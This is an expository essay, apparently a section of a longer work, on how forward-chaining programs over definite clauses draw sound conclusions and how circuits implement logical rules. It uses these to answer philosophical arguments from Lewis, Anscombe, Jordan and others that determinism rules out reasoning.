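The completeness proof depends on the form of definite clauses. It uses a smallest model, which contains only what is true in every model, and premises with "or" may have no such model. For example, the premise "either the breaker has tripped or the bulb has failed" has one model in which only the breaker has tripped and another in which only the bulb has failed. Neither statement is true in both, so a smallest model would contain neither, but that would make the premise false. A program that only adds symbols to a set cannot represent this premise without guessing which half is true.

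If the electrician then finds that the bulb is good, it follows that the breaker has tripped. This step uses a rule called resolution, which takes two lists of alternatives, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair, and combines the remaining alternatives. From "tripped or failed" and "not failed", it gives "tripped".

Resolution can also use a rule backwards correctly. The rule for w3 is equivalent to "w3 is live, or w5 is not live, or the breaker is not on". If the electrician finds that w5 is live and w3 is dead, two applications of resolution leave "the breaker is not on". This is valid because a rule with a false conclusion must have at least one false condition. The backward-running program had only a true conclusion, from which nothing follows about the conditions.

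Martin (2010), in the lecture slides *Logic*, notes that resolution is sound and complete for propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". To test a conclusion, a program adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. This search can take much longer than forward chaining. Checking every case, the other obvious method, quickly becomes impractical. Martin gives the example of a program that explores a small cave in a computer game, using 64 symbols and 155 sentences. A table of all its cases would have about 18 billion billion rows.

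### Questions that no program can always settle

With rules that have variables and can build new names, a sound program may never finish. Shahin (2026), in *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean*, gives an example with two clauses:

```
R(0)
R(x + 1) if R(x)
```

A forward-chaining program derives R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on without end. If the question is R(77), it answers yes after 78 items. If the clauses do not entail the fact in question, it keeps deriving items forever and never answers no.

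In infinite runs, the order of the steps matters in one respect. If a program always took the newest item first, it would go on counting and never reach an older fact on the agenda about the house. A queue avoids this because only finitely many items are ever ahead of any given one. Apt (1998), in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation*, proved that order does not affect the final result as long as the run is fair, meaning that every function keeps being applied.

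*Logical Inference* (2005), a set of lecture slides, describes entailment for such clauses as semidecidable. If the clauses entail the conclusion, a program can always find this out eventually, but no program can give the correct yes or no in every case. The reason is that definite clauses can describe the running of any computer program, one step per rule:

```
state(2, s(X)) if state(1, X)
halts if state(9, X)
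```

Here s(X) is the number after X. The first clause describes an instruction that adds 1 to a counter and moves from line 1 to line 2, and the second describes a program that stops at line 9. With a few counters, clauses of this kind can describe any program, and they entail "halts" exactly when that program eventually stops. A method that could always determine entailment could therefore also determine whether any given program stops.

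Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop on that input. If one could, someone could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. Randomness does not help, because a deterministic program can follow every possible sequence of coin tosses in turn.

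Arithmetic is harder still, because no proof method rich enough to represent it is both sound and complete. Poole and Mackworth sketch this result, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, using the statement "this statement cannot be proven". If the method proves the statement, it has proved something false. If it does not, the statement is true but the method cannot prove it.

### The validity requirement

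The validity requirement applies only to conclusions that a reasoner draws. Ben did not violate it by failing to connect the rule about Mondays with the calendar, and a program that counts forever without answering does not violate it either. Soundness is enough to meet the requirement, and the forward-chaining program is sound for every set of definite clauses, whatever the order of its steps. The backward-running program violates the requirement when it concludes from live_w3 that the breaker is on, even if the breaker happens to be on.

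A program that always printed "lit_l2" would also meet the requirement when given the original eight clauses, because they entail lit_l2. If someone deleted up_s3, that program would still print "lit_l2", although the conclusion would no longer follow, while the forward-chaining program would answer no.

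## How a physical cause can follow a rule of logic

The soundness proof is about a list of instructions. A computer that runs them is a physical object, in which charges move because of electric forces. The third rule of the wiring program shows how engineers can make the charges go where a rule of logic requires:

```
live_w4 if live_w3 and up_s3
```

### From a rule to a circuit

Suppose a chip has a wire for each of these three symbols. A high voltage on a wire means its symbol is among the known facts or conclusions, and a low voltage means it is not. On a chip that runs on 1 volt, the designer might count anything above 0.7 volts as high and anything below 0.3 volts as low.

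The wires for live_w3 and up_s3 run into an AND gate, a circuit whose output is high only if both its inputs are high. A common design uses six transistors, which are switches that a voltage turns on or off. Two of them sit in series between a point inside the gate and ground, and each conducts only if its input is high. If both inputs are high, the path to ground is complete and the charge at the inner point drains away. A low input breaks the path and turns on one of two other transistors, which connects the inner point to the 1-volt supply. The last two transistors reverse the result, so the output is high when the inner point is low.

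| live_w3 (volts) | up_s3 (volts) | Inner point (volts) | live_w4 (volts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No row has two high inputs and a low output, which is the only combination that would break the rule.

Three such gates in a chain can carry out the whole program, since the first rule has a single condition and needs only a plain wire. An ordinary computer stores the rules and their counts in memory instead of having a gate for every rule. Other circuits, made of the same kinds of gate, subtract 1 from a count and test whether it has reached zero. The zero test, for example, is another AND, because a count is zero if its first binary digit is 0 and its second is 0, and so on.

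The house contains something similar, since w4 is live only if w3 is live and s3 is up. Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, expressed this resemblance as algebra. He studied circuits of relays, which are switches operated by an electromagnet, and wrote 1 for an open circuit and 0 for a closed one. Two switches in series leave the circuit open if either is open, so he wrote a series connection as a sum and matched it with "or". Two switches in parallel leave it open only if both are open, so he wrote a parallel connection as a product and matched it with "and". The opposite convention seems more natural for s3, because the electrician wants to know when current flows, and Shannon pointed out that it would give exactly the same theorems. He preferred his own because sums are easier to manipulate than products, and because his quantities behaved much like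 impedance, which engineers already used.

Shannon then showed that the algebra of these circuits satisfies a standard set of postulates for propositional logic, so every theorem of that logic is also true of relays. In one of his examples, a few lines of algebra reduce a circuit from 13 contacts to six, and the smaller circuit opens and closes under exactly the same conditions. According to Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, engineers could at first use Shannon's algebra in only a few situations, and only alongside other techniques.

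Shannon also described a circuit that can store a fact. A relay closes when a starting switch closes and stays closed, even if the starting switch opens again, until someone opens a separate stopping switch. It stays closed because its current can also flow through one of its own contacts, which is in parallel with the starting switch. If such a relay stands for up_s3, closing the starting switch for a moment adds the fact, and opening the stopping switch deletes it.

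### How meanings stay in step with shapes

When the program matches the fact up_s3 with the condition up_s3 in a rule, the processor compares two patterns of bits without examining the switch on the wall. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is computation on symbols in the brain, applied this limit to all computational processes. They can respond to a symbol's form, which for most purposes means its shape, but not to its meaning.

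Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explained how the results can make sense by comparing a computer to a game that plays itself. A game has tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves are allowed. In the wiring program, the tokens are the symbols, the starting position is the list of facts, and each move adds a symbol. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are allowed. But someone can also interpret the tokens, for example by taking up_s3 to mean that a certain switch is up. The tokens then have what Haugeland calls two lives, as meaningless markers and as statements that are true or false.

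The moves of the game agree with the meanings of the tokens if the rules are truth-preserving, meaning that a position with only true tokens never leads to one with a false token. Anyone who starts from true tokens and obeys such rules will reach only true ones, without thinking about meaning. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". For definite clauses, this property is called soundness. It holds under every interpretation, so someone could replace up_s3 with "teapot" throughout and the program would still go through the same eight steps.

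Haugeland's scheme also needs tokens whose shapes nobody can confuse. He imagined keeping track of poker bets with plastic chips worth 100, 10 and 1, or with tablespoons of coloured sand with the same values. Players can count chips exactly, but if their measurements of the sand are off by 2 per cent, the six large spoonfuls in a bet of 613 add an error of about 12 units, four times the value of the three small ones. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 volts makes voltages more like chips, because each gate turns a slightly weak high input into a full high output, so small errors do not build up along the chain.

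A process that responds only to shape responds the same way to false statements as to true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* retells Fodor's comparison of this to a vending machine. A coin is a real quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds to features that a good counterfeit shares. It still works well enough because things with those features are almost always quarters. The wiring program likewise relies on someone to keep its list of facts accurate.

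### Deleting a premise

Deleting the fact up_s3 is a first test of the dependence requirement, that the reasoner must reach the conclusion because of the premises. The program then returns no, because the count for the live_w4 rule stays at 1. In the circuit, the up_s3 wire is low, so the inner point of the gate stays at 1 volt and live_w4 stays low. Deleting any other fact or rule also stops the program from deriving lit_l2, since the derivation needs all eight clauses.

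Deletion alone is too easy a test, because a program that counts the lines in its file and prints "lit_l2" whenever there are eight would pass every deletion test without reading the premises. Replacing up_s3 with up_s9, a fact about some other switch, or adding a ninth line about a lamp next door would expose it. The forward-chaining program correctly returns no after the replacement and yes after the addition, while the line-counting program gets both wrong. Since forward chaining is both sound and complete, its answer about lit_l2 changes under an edit exactly when the edit changes whether the clauses entail lit_l2. This match across edits is much stronger evidence of dependence than the result of a single deletion.

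Deleting a fact can also fail to reveal a dependence that exists. Suppose the house has a second working breaker, cb2, so that live_w3 follows from two rules, and the program derives it first from the rule for cb1. If someone deletes ok_cb1, the program still derives lit_l2 through cb2, even though the original run used ok_cb1. The original run still meets the requirement, because without ok_cb1 the program would have reached the conclusion by a different derivation.

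The test works because someone can add or remove a stored premise, which nobody can do with the entailment. After someone deletes up_s3, the original eight clauses still entail lit_l2, but the program no longer has all eight. There is no possible situation in which those eight clauses do not entail lit_l2, so asking what the program would have derived in that case is like asking what a calculator would show if 7 were even. The entailment is not located anywhere in the machine and does not happen at any time, so it cannot be one of the events that lead to the conclusion.

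An engineer can, however, change whether the machine conforms to the entailment. If the AND gate for live_w4 were an OR gate, whose output is high when either input is high, the circuit would derive live_w4 with the switch down. Whether this gate conforms to a rule of logic is therefore a physical fact about it, and the gate can fail to conform. Suppes (2007), in *Causality and Computation*, thought that the idea of a correct computation remains relevant to real machines despite power cuts and faulty parts. It works as other standards do, and people can expect a machine to meet it most of the time. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who treated error as an essential part of the process and worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components. Suppes also observed that a standard of correctness leaves most individual steps open, so many different physical processes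 can satisfy it.

### The objection that only voltages do any work

A physicist could explain everything that happens in the gate without mentioning a switch, a house or a rule. The voltage at the inner point falls because two transistors conduct, and they conduct because of the voltages on their inputs. It seems to follow that the premise up_s3 has no effect and that logic is only a convenient way of describing the result.

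The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument of this kind, though he directed it at a view of the mind. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a conflict between four principles:

1. Some events have mental causes, as when Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
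3. Mental causes of behaviour are distinct from physical causes of behaviour.
4. No event has "more than one sufficient cause occurring at any given time", apart from coincidences, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.

If the nerve signals in Jennie's arm are sufficient for her to eat the peach, the principle about sufficient causes rules out her desire as a separate cause. Her desire also can't be a second cause that coincides by chance, like the lightning. People act for reasons hundreds of times a day, and it would be extraordinary if two independent causes coincided each time. Kim directed this argument at philosophers who accept the first three principles and want mental causes to be real but distinct from physical ones.

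By this argument, the program's voltages are enough to produce its output, so the stored premise causes nothing unless it is identical to some voltage. Several philosophers find this conclusion too broad to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument casts doubt on whether any property that different physical states can produce has effects, including the properties that biologists and geologists study. Others reply that showing how widely a problem applies does not solve it, and that we still need an explanation of how such properties can have effects.

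In a single chip, the stored premise is the high voltage on a certain wire, so the premise and the voltage are not two causes competing for the same effect. But the same premise can also be a closed relay or a card in a box, and these have no voltage in common. Haugeland gives the example of a game of jumping pegs, which could also be played with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters. Even a game of moving dominoes between two baskets can be the same game, because each of its positions and moves corresponds to a position or move of the pegs. Suppose a relay machine, a chip and a clerk with cards all run the wiring program. All three derive lit_l2, and all three stop deriving it when someone removes up_s3. A separate physical account of each would leave out what they have in common, which is that each adds a conclusion only when it has all the conditions for it.

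A shared pattern might only summarize causes and not be one. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that a cause must make a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect would occur with it and not without it. Suppose the up_s3 wire is at 0.98 volts. At 0.95 volts the output would still have been high, so the exact voltage makes no difference. If the program had not stored the premise, the output would have been low. On this account, the premise is a better candidate for the cause than the exact voltage, and the deletion test is also a test for causes.

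Kim objected that a difference of this kind can hold without causation. A knife's shadow cuts nothing, yet if there had been no shadow, there would have been no knife and so no cut. But turning out the lamp would remove the shadow while the knife went on cutting, whereas nobody can delete up_s3 and leave the output high without also altering the gate or supplying the voltage some other way. Michael Baumgartner objected that a fair test would change the premise while holding the underlying physical state fixed, which is impossible. James Woodward, whose account of causation rests on such tests, replied that we need not hold the physical state fixed when it is what makes the premise present. This seems right for the program, since deleting a premise consists in changing the memory.

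Sydney Shoemaker's proposal explains how both levels can cause the same effect without causing it twice. He held that the causal powers of a higher-level property are a subset of those of the physical property that produces it on a given occasion. Being anywhere above 0.7 volts gives the wire the power to turn on the gate. Being at 0.98 volts gives it that power and others, such as the power to move a voltmeter's needle to 0.98. The encyclopedia compares this to Gus stepping on Lilian's toe, where Gus and his foot both hurt her but she is hurt only once.

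Even if Kim is right that causing must mean producing, and that only physical properties produce anything, the program still meets the dependence requirement. The conclusion only has to come about through the premises, in whatever physical form the machine stores them. Logic does not have to exert an extra force on the electrons, and a working gate needs no such force.

### What triggers the output and what set up the gate

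Another question is why the gate responds as it does. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, which come before an effect and bring it about, from structuring causes, which make a trigger have the effect it has. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

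When up_s3 goes high, it triggers the rise in live_w4. The structuring cause is whatever led to the gate being an AND gate rather than an OR gate. The designers chose an AND gate because the rule has two conditions and its conclusion does not follow from either one alone. If they had used an OR gate by mistake, live_w4 would have been high in a test with the switch down, and they would have replaced the gate. The entailment did not itself move any charge, but the designers' understanding of it helps explain why charges in this chip move in a way that fits it.

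Dretske wanted to show that what a belief represents can help explain behaviour, even though biological events trigger each movement. He was answering a worry he had expressed himself. *It Is What You Think* quotes his remark that being a belief might be as irrelevant to what a person does as a brick's having been made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics objected that his answer explains why one type of state leads to one type of movement, but not what the content contributes on each occasion.

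This criticism is correct for the gate but not serious. Once the chip is finished, the voltages are enough to produce the output of any particular run, and the designers' reasons add nothing new. But the arrangement those reasons produced is present in every run, and a different arrangement would give a different output. The harder question is whether the logic belongs to the program or to the designers, since the reasons were theirs.

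Figdor (2008) argues that the case against meanings having causal effects rests on an unsupported assumption about how brains are organised. This may help to show that the meanings of beliefs have effects, but it does not apply to the program, whose designers made sure that it responds only to the shapes of symbols.

### Due to reason, or only in accordance with it

Victor Reppert, who defends the argument from reason, accepts that a machine can match inputs with outputs according to the rules of logic. He thinks someone might even train rats to run mazes in a way that embodies those rules. In his view, this gives results *in accordance with* reason, whereas a rational thinker reaches conclusions *due to* reason, because the thinker recognises them as rational. Secular Frontier's *The Laws of Physics and the Laws of Logic* reports and rejects this position, which it takes to imply that the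 laws of logic must have causal powers.

A process can accord with a rule of logic without following it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a machine that prints syllogisms at random. After a million invalid ones, it happens to print that humans are animals, that animals are mortal and that humans are therefore mortal. The conclusion follows, but the machine did not print it because of the premises. Changing "mortal" to "feathered" in the second premise would have left the third line as it was. In the forward-chaining program, the corresponding edit changes or removes the conclusion. The program therefore does not merely accord with the rule, if mere accordance means agreeing with it by luck.

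Reppert could reply that a well-built machine only replaces luck with good engineering. *The Laws of Physics and the Laws of Logic* appeals in response to reliabilism, the view that a belief is warranted if it comes from a process that reliably leads to truth. On this view, a faculty that concludes something when, and only when, the premises entail it would produce warranted conclusions, even if its owner could not name a rule of inference such as modus tollens. For example, when Sherlock Holmes heard that the dog did not bark, he concluded at once that it knew the intruder, without reciting any premises to himself.

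The forward-chaining program fits this description closely, since it derives a symbol when, and only when, its clauses entail that symbol. This does not settle whether the program has beliefs that could be warranted. Reliabilism also shows why the laws of logic do not need causal powers, since a process can be reliable because of how its parts work, and none of those parts has to be a law. If "due to reason" means that the premises brought about the conclusion through a mechanism that preserves truth, the program's conclusions are due to reason. But Reppert's word is "recognised", and no step of the program recognises that a rule is valid. The program subtracts 1 from a count and adds the conclusion when the count reaches zero.

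## Whether determinism rules out reasoning

Several philosophers have argued that nobody could reason if earlier causes fixed every thought. Most of their arguments include a general claim about what a deterministic or wholly physical process cannot do. The wiring program is deterministic and physical, so it is a counterexample to any such claim that concerns only validity or dependence. Some of these philosophers hold that reasoning requires more than validity and dependence, and the program does not refute their arguments.

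### Lewis's rule of 1947

The best-known argument that determinism rules out reasoning comes from *Miracles* (Lewis, 1947), in which C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, used it to prepare for a defence of miracles. He directed it against naturalism, the belief that nothing exists except nature, a single system in which every event happens because other events have happened. Naturalism in this sense includes determinism and also excludes a God outside nature, but the argument depends only on the claim about causes.

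Lewis compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog dangerous. In one, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, the dog is black, and the man has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood. Both explain the belief, but only the first gives anyone else a reason to share it. The difference is not in the strength of the causes, since a childhood fear can be irresistible. Lewis put it down to the fear's being an irrational cause, and he generalised:

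1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. Therefore, if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

He used "valid" to mean roughly "a trustworthy guide to truth". He added that, on a naturalist's view, the finest scientific reasoning has the same sort of cause as the thoughts of a man with a piece of bone pressing on his brain.

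The program is a test case for Lewis's rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Electric forces fully explain why the wire for live_w4 goes to a high voltage, and an electric force is not a reason. But the conclusion follows from the premises, and the program would not have derived it without them. If an "irrational" cause is any cause that is not itself a piece of reasoning, the rule is false for conclusions of this kind. If it is a cause like the fear of black dogs, the rule is plausible, but naturalism does not imply that every thought has such a cause. Lewis needed the second meaning for the rule and the first for the premise about naturalism.

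### Anscombe's reply

Elizabeth Anscombe made this criticism in February 1948 at the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society of which Lewis was president. She reprinted her paper, with a short note by Lewis, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She listed passion, self-interest and stubborn loyalty to a party as things people normally count as irrational causes of belief. If someone added brain tumours, jaundice and arthritis, she said, we would object that these belong on a different list, of conditions we may have learned to associate with unreasonable beliefs. Lewis had pointed out that nobody looks for the rats that a man with delirium tremens reports. Anscombe replied that we ignore him only because we already know that people in his condition see things that are not there.

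On her view, a causal explanation discredits a thought only if we know that opinions with that sort of cause are always or usually unreasonable. Likewise, learning that a program is deterministic is no reason to doubt its answers, but learning that it infers the "if" part of a rule from the "then" part is a good reason, because conclusions reached that way are often false.

Anscombe also asked what naturalism could take away from the meaning of the word "valid". People explain the word by giving examples of good and bad arguments and showing why the conclusions of the bad ones do not follow. They could still do this if scientists explained every human utterance. The argument "The bakery never opens on Mondays, and today is Monday, so it will not open today" would remain valid whatever anyone discovered about Anna's brain.

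Lewis could reply that the question was about Anna's reasoning, and that a complete physical explanation would leave that reasoning no role. Anscombe illustrated this with a man who claims to have killed someone by an act of will. If a bullet through the heart fully explains the death, his claim fails. She answered that an explanation is "full" only for a particular kind of question. A person who gives reasons for a belief is not reporting an observed regularity between events, as a scientist does in stating a causal law. If the reasons are good and are really the person's own, the thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

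The program supports Anscombe's claim that the explanations need not compete, since the machine stores the premises as voltages. It gives less support to her separation of reasons from causes. In the discussion after the paper, Lewis said that recognising a ground can cause a person to assent, and that assent is rational only when it is caused in this way. Anscombe thought he was still confusing having reasons with having reasoned. But the dependence requirement supports Lewis here, because Ben knew the rule about Mondays and what day it was, and so had good reasons to believe that the bakery was closed, but he didn't believe it for those reasons.

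### Two senses of "because"

Lewis revised the chapter for a new edition in 1960. According to Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*, he kept the first six paragraphs, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, and removed the word "irrational" from the chapter altogether. The revised chapter, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, distinguishes two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces evidence, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Lewis called these the relations of Cause and Effect and of Ground and Consequent. His new argument runs roughly as follows:

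1. A train of thought can reach the truth, except by luck, only if each step follows from its grounds.
2. Each step is also an event, so it must have a cause.
3. Unless the grounds help to cause the step, its following from them is a coincidence.
4. If naturalism is true, the grounds do not help to cause it.
5. Therefore, if naturalism is true, our trains of thought reach the truth only by luck.

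A naturalist can accept the premise about coincidence, which amounts to the dependence requirement. The lecture notes *Lewis on Naturalism* similarly state that our inferences are not reasonable in general if having or lacking rational grounds makes no causal difference to them. The dispute is over whether naturalism rules out this causal influence.

Lewis thought determinism rules out reasoning, and asked how "such a trifle as lack of logical grounds" could prevent a belief from occurring. In the wiring program, a lack of logical grounds does prevent a conclusion, because without up_s3 the count for the live_w4 rule never reaches zero and the program never derives lit_l2.

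A belief can be fully caused and still depend on its grounds. Lewis had in mind the common assumption that such a belief would have arisen whether or not it had grounds. The causes of lit_l2 guarantee it, but they include the stored premises, so removing a premise removes a cause. The assumption fits fatalism better than determinism. Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, explains the difference with the legend of Oedipus, who was to meet his doom whatever he did to avoid it. A determinist need only say that Oedipus's actions had sufficient causes, and different actions might have led to a different end. A program that prints "lit_l2" whatever its clauses is like Oedipus. The forward-chaining program is also deterministic, but its output depends on its clauses.

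Lewis considered whether one thought might cause another simply by being a ground for it. He rejected this because people who think "This is glass" do not go on to think everything that follows from it. He concluded that being a ground is not enough, and that one thought leads to the next only when the thinker sees that the first supports the second.

If the forward-chaining program runs until its agenda is empty, it derives every symbol that its clauses entail, which Lewis thought people could not do. But a process can be selective without seeing grounds as grounds. A backward-chaining program, for example, uses only clauses that bear on the question it is given. So the fact that people draw only some conclusions does not show that they must see grounds as grounds.

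Lewis also argued that knowing something must depend on the thing known, just as hearing must depend on a sound. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in someone's ears, the person is not hearing anything. Similarly, if a chip's wire for lit_l2 is stuck at a high voltage, its output does not depend on the premises, and a complete explanation of the output would not mention them. In a working chip, a complete explanation has to include the voltages that store the premises, so an output can have a full physical explanation and still depend on the premises.

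Anscombe thought Lewis's new chapter was "much less slick" than the old one and closer to the real difficulty. But she said that he had not explored its crucial idea, an act of knowing determined solely by what is known, and that nobody had yet explained how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief. The counts and the soundness proof explain that connection for the program, but they don't explain what seeing a ground consists in, if this is something more.

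### Jordan's "assured congruence"

James Jordan published a version of the argument in 1969 that does not depend on calling causes irrational. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, examine it as a typical attempt to show that determinism defeats itself. It can be set out like this:

1. If determinism is true, earlier conditions settle what people believe, and which evidence and principles of inference they accept.
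2. These conditions have "no assured congruence" with the merits of what people believe or with standards of sound argument.
3. Nobody can believe something rationally without such a congruence.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody can rationally believe anything, including determinism.

The program is a counterexample to the premise that nothing assures a match between what a deterministic process derives and what follows from the statements it is given. It is provably sound, so everything it derives from a set of definite clauses follows from them. It is also complete for single symbols, so it derives every single symbol that follows. The backward-running program is just as deterministic, but its conclusions need not follow from what it is given. Determinism therefore neither ensures such a match nor prevents one.

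The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum gave a similar answer without the mathematics. As Boyle and colleagues report, he objected that arguments like Jordan's rest on a confusion between causing a belief and forcing it on someone. True and false beliefs both have causes, he said, and whether a belief is warranted depends on the kind of cause. A person's belief is warranted when they hold it in response to awareness of the evidence for it. He added that an uncaused belief would be no better, since there would be no reason to accept it over an arbitrary alternative. The forward-chaining and backward-running programs illustrate his point about kinds of causes, though neither is obviously aware of anything.

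The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that a calculating machine operates by causes and also according to logical laws. Jordan replied that people build calculating machines to conform to standards of correct calculation. If causes determined people in the same way, he argued, they would have no means of finding out whether their own beliefs conformed to such standards. They could not recognise their mistakes, and if they suspected one, they could be right only by chance.

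Part of this reply is about the designers, and it raises the question of whose logic the machine uses. The part about mistakes is wrong as a claim about deterministic processes in general. The small proof checker that Tantow and colleagues verified is deterministic, and it is designed to reject faulty derivations. If the backward-running program submitted a proof that cb1 works because w3 is live, the checker would reject it every time, because none of the four rules has ok_cb1 as its conclusion. One deterministic process can therefore reliably catch another's errors, and determinism doesn't prevent both from being parts of a single system.

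Any argument that the checker or our own thinking is reliable must itself use reasoning. Boyle and colleagues suggest that a determinist could explain scientifically how people acquired a capacity for truth, for example that it helped them to survive. Lewis had already objected that to argue that our habits of thought are useful, and so must be at least partly true, is to make an inference, when the reliability of inference is what is in question. The same objection applies to the soundness proof, which a person has to follow by reasoning. But it applies equally if determinism is false, because someone with an undetermined mind would also have to reason to prove that reasoning is reliable. This circularity is a problem for anyone who tries to justify reason from outside, so it cannot count against determinism in particular.

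Soundness answers only part of Jordan's concern, because it guarantees that conclusions follow from premises but not that the premises are true. He also asked how people come to accept evidence and principles, whereas the wiring program starts with its facts and rules. The program therefore refutes the general claim that determining conditions cannot be congruent with good argument. Whether the conditions that determine human beliefs are congruent with it is a question about brains and their history.

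### Eccles, Churchland and the vitalist

The neurophysiologist John Eccles argued that a person who denies free will has to use it to make the denial. Smith quotes his claim that, if determinism were true, our reasoning would be "merely the automatic response of a nervous system", one that genes had built and conditioning had shaped. Eccles thought this incompatible with reasoned argument. The argument has this form:

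1. Anyone who argues for determinism is reasoning.
2. If determinism is true, what we call reasoning is an automatic response.
3. An automatic response is not reasoning.
4. Therefore, anyone who argues for determinism presupposes that it is false.

The program is a test case for the claim that an automatic response is not reasoning. Its response is completely automatic, yet it derives its conclusion from the premises by steps that guarantee that the conclusion follows. Eccles was wrong if he meant that an automatic response cannot do this. He may have meant that reasoning also requires something else, such as consciousness, but showing that a response is automatic does not show that this is missing.

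The philosopher Patricia Churchland replied to Eccles in 1981. In her view, determinism implies that people's reasoning has causes, not that they do not reason. She compared Eccles with a vitalist, who believes that a vital spirit makes living things alive. A vitalist might argue that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit refutes themselves, because without it they would be dead and unable to argue. The mistake is to assume that life requires vital spirit, which the opponent denies. Eccles likewise assumed that reasoning requires freedom from causes, which a determinist denies.

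Smith thought that both sides had misstated the dispute. Churchland took her opponents to be saying that free actions have no causes, but they can accept that a free action has many necessary causes and deny only that these are sufficient. On that view, the person could have acted differently even if everything beforehand had been the same. Her opponents described determinists as believing that only accident connects the causes of a belief with its truth, which no determinist has to believe. Smith still agreed with Churchland that Eccles's argument begs the question. He thought the vitalist comparison exposes a bad premise but does not discredit self-refutation arguments in general, since someone who claimed that nothing exists would refute the claim by making it.

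His correction to Churchland does not save Eccles's argument. On the more careful version, reasoning requires that the earlier causes be insufficient for the conclusion. But eight stored clauses and a working machine are sufficient for lit_l2, and the derivation is still valid and still depends on its premises. An opponent of determinism would have to show that reasoning requires something else that determinism excludes.

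### The argument from norms

Boyle and colleagues thought that Jordan and most of his predecessors had begged the question, and they tried to do better. By determinism they meant the view that people never choose among genuinely open alternatives, however strongly they feel that they do. Their argument, somewhat shortened, is this:

1. Determinism is a hypothesis, and anyone who argues for it relies on a rule of simplicity, that one ought not to add needless factors to an explanation.
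2. This rule is a norm, which people can follow or ignore.
3. If determinism is true, causes produce the determinist's "ought", and other causes produce the opponent's contrary "ought", so the determinist cannot exclude the opponent's position.
4. A norm that people can follow or ignore has force only if someone can choose freely.
5. Therefore, determinists rely on something that makes determinism false.

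Boyle and his colleagues claim only that someone can choose freely, not that anyone has. They give the analogy of a sleeper who is asked "Can you respond to this question?" and mumbles "No". The reply is false even if the sleeper never wakes, because it is itself a response.

The program is relevant to the premise that a determinist cannot exclude the opponent's position. Causes produced both positions, but that does not make them equally good, just as the forward-chaining program and the backward-running one are both deterministic but not equally sound. A deterministic program could even apply a rule of simplicity. Given two sets of clauses that both entail an electrician's observations, it could return the set with fewer clauses. That set would be simpler even though causes determined the selection.

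Boyle and his colleagues could accept all this and say that it misses their point, because they distinguish the necessity of logic from the force of a norm. A person who understands "Both P and not P" cannot help rejecting it, but people can understand the rule of simplicity and still ignore it. In their view, a program that returns the simpler set of clauses would merely behave as the rule recommends, whereas a person ought to follow the rule, and "ought" makes no sense without a choice. The program cannot settle whether they are right about this, because nobody supposes that it has obligations.

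Smith criticised a later, book-length version of the argument, which relies on the idea that determinists must rationally exclude free choice although no norm of rationality excludes it. He replied that determinists reject free choice because they think it false or poorly supported, and do not need to say that believing in it breaks a norm of rationality.

### Whether a reasoner must be able to judge otherwise

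A more recent argument is also based on what people ought to do. In *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018), the philosopher Robert Lockie argued that to be justified in a belief is to have met one's intellectual obligations, such as weighing the evidence fairly. Nobody has an obligation that they are unable to meet, so justification requires some control over how one thinks. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have thought otherwise than they did, so nobody would be justified in believing anything, including determinism. The Christian apologist Tim Stratton's freethinking argument uses a related premise, that rationality and knowledge require libertarian free will, which is the ability to choose differently in exactly the same circumstances.

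Correct inference requires that the program could have answered otherwise in one sense, but not in another. The program could have answered no if someone had deleted up_s3, and this ability is essential because without it the answer would not depend on the premises. But the ability to give a different answer with the same clauses and the same working machine would be a defect. A program that could fail to derive lit_l2 from all eight clauses would be incomplete, and one that could derive it without up_s3 would be unsound.

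When an argument is clear, people, like deterministic programs, seem unable to reach a different conclusion. Someone who understands that the bakery never opens on Mondays and that today is Monday cannot conclude that it will open today, or at least would not reason any better if they could. Boyle and colleagues, who defend free choice, write that a person who understands their own argument "cannot help but assent" to its conclusion. If such assent can be rational, rationality doesn't always require the ability to judge otherwise.

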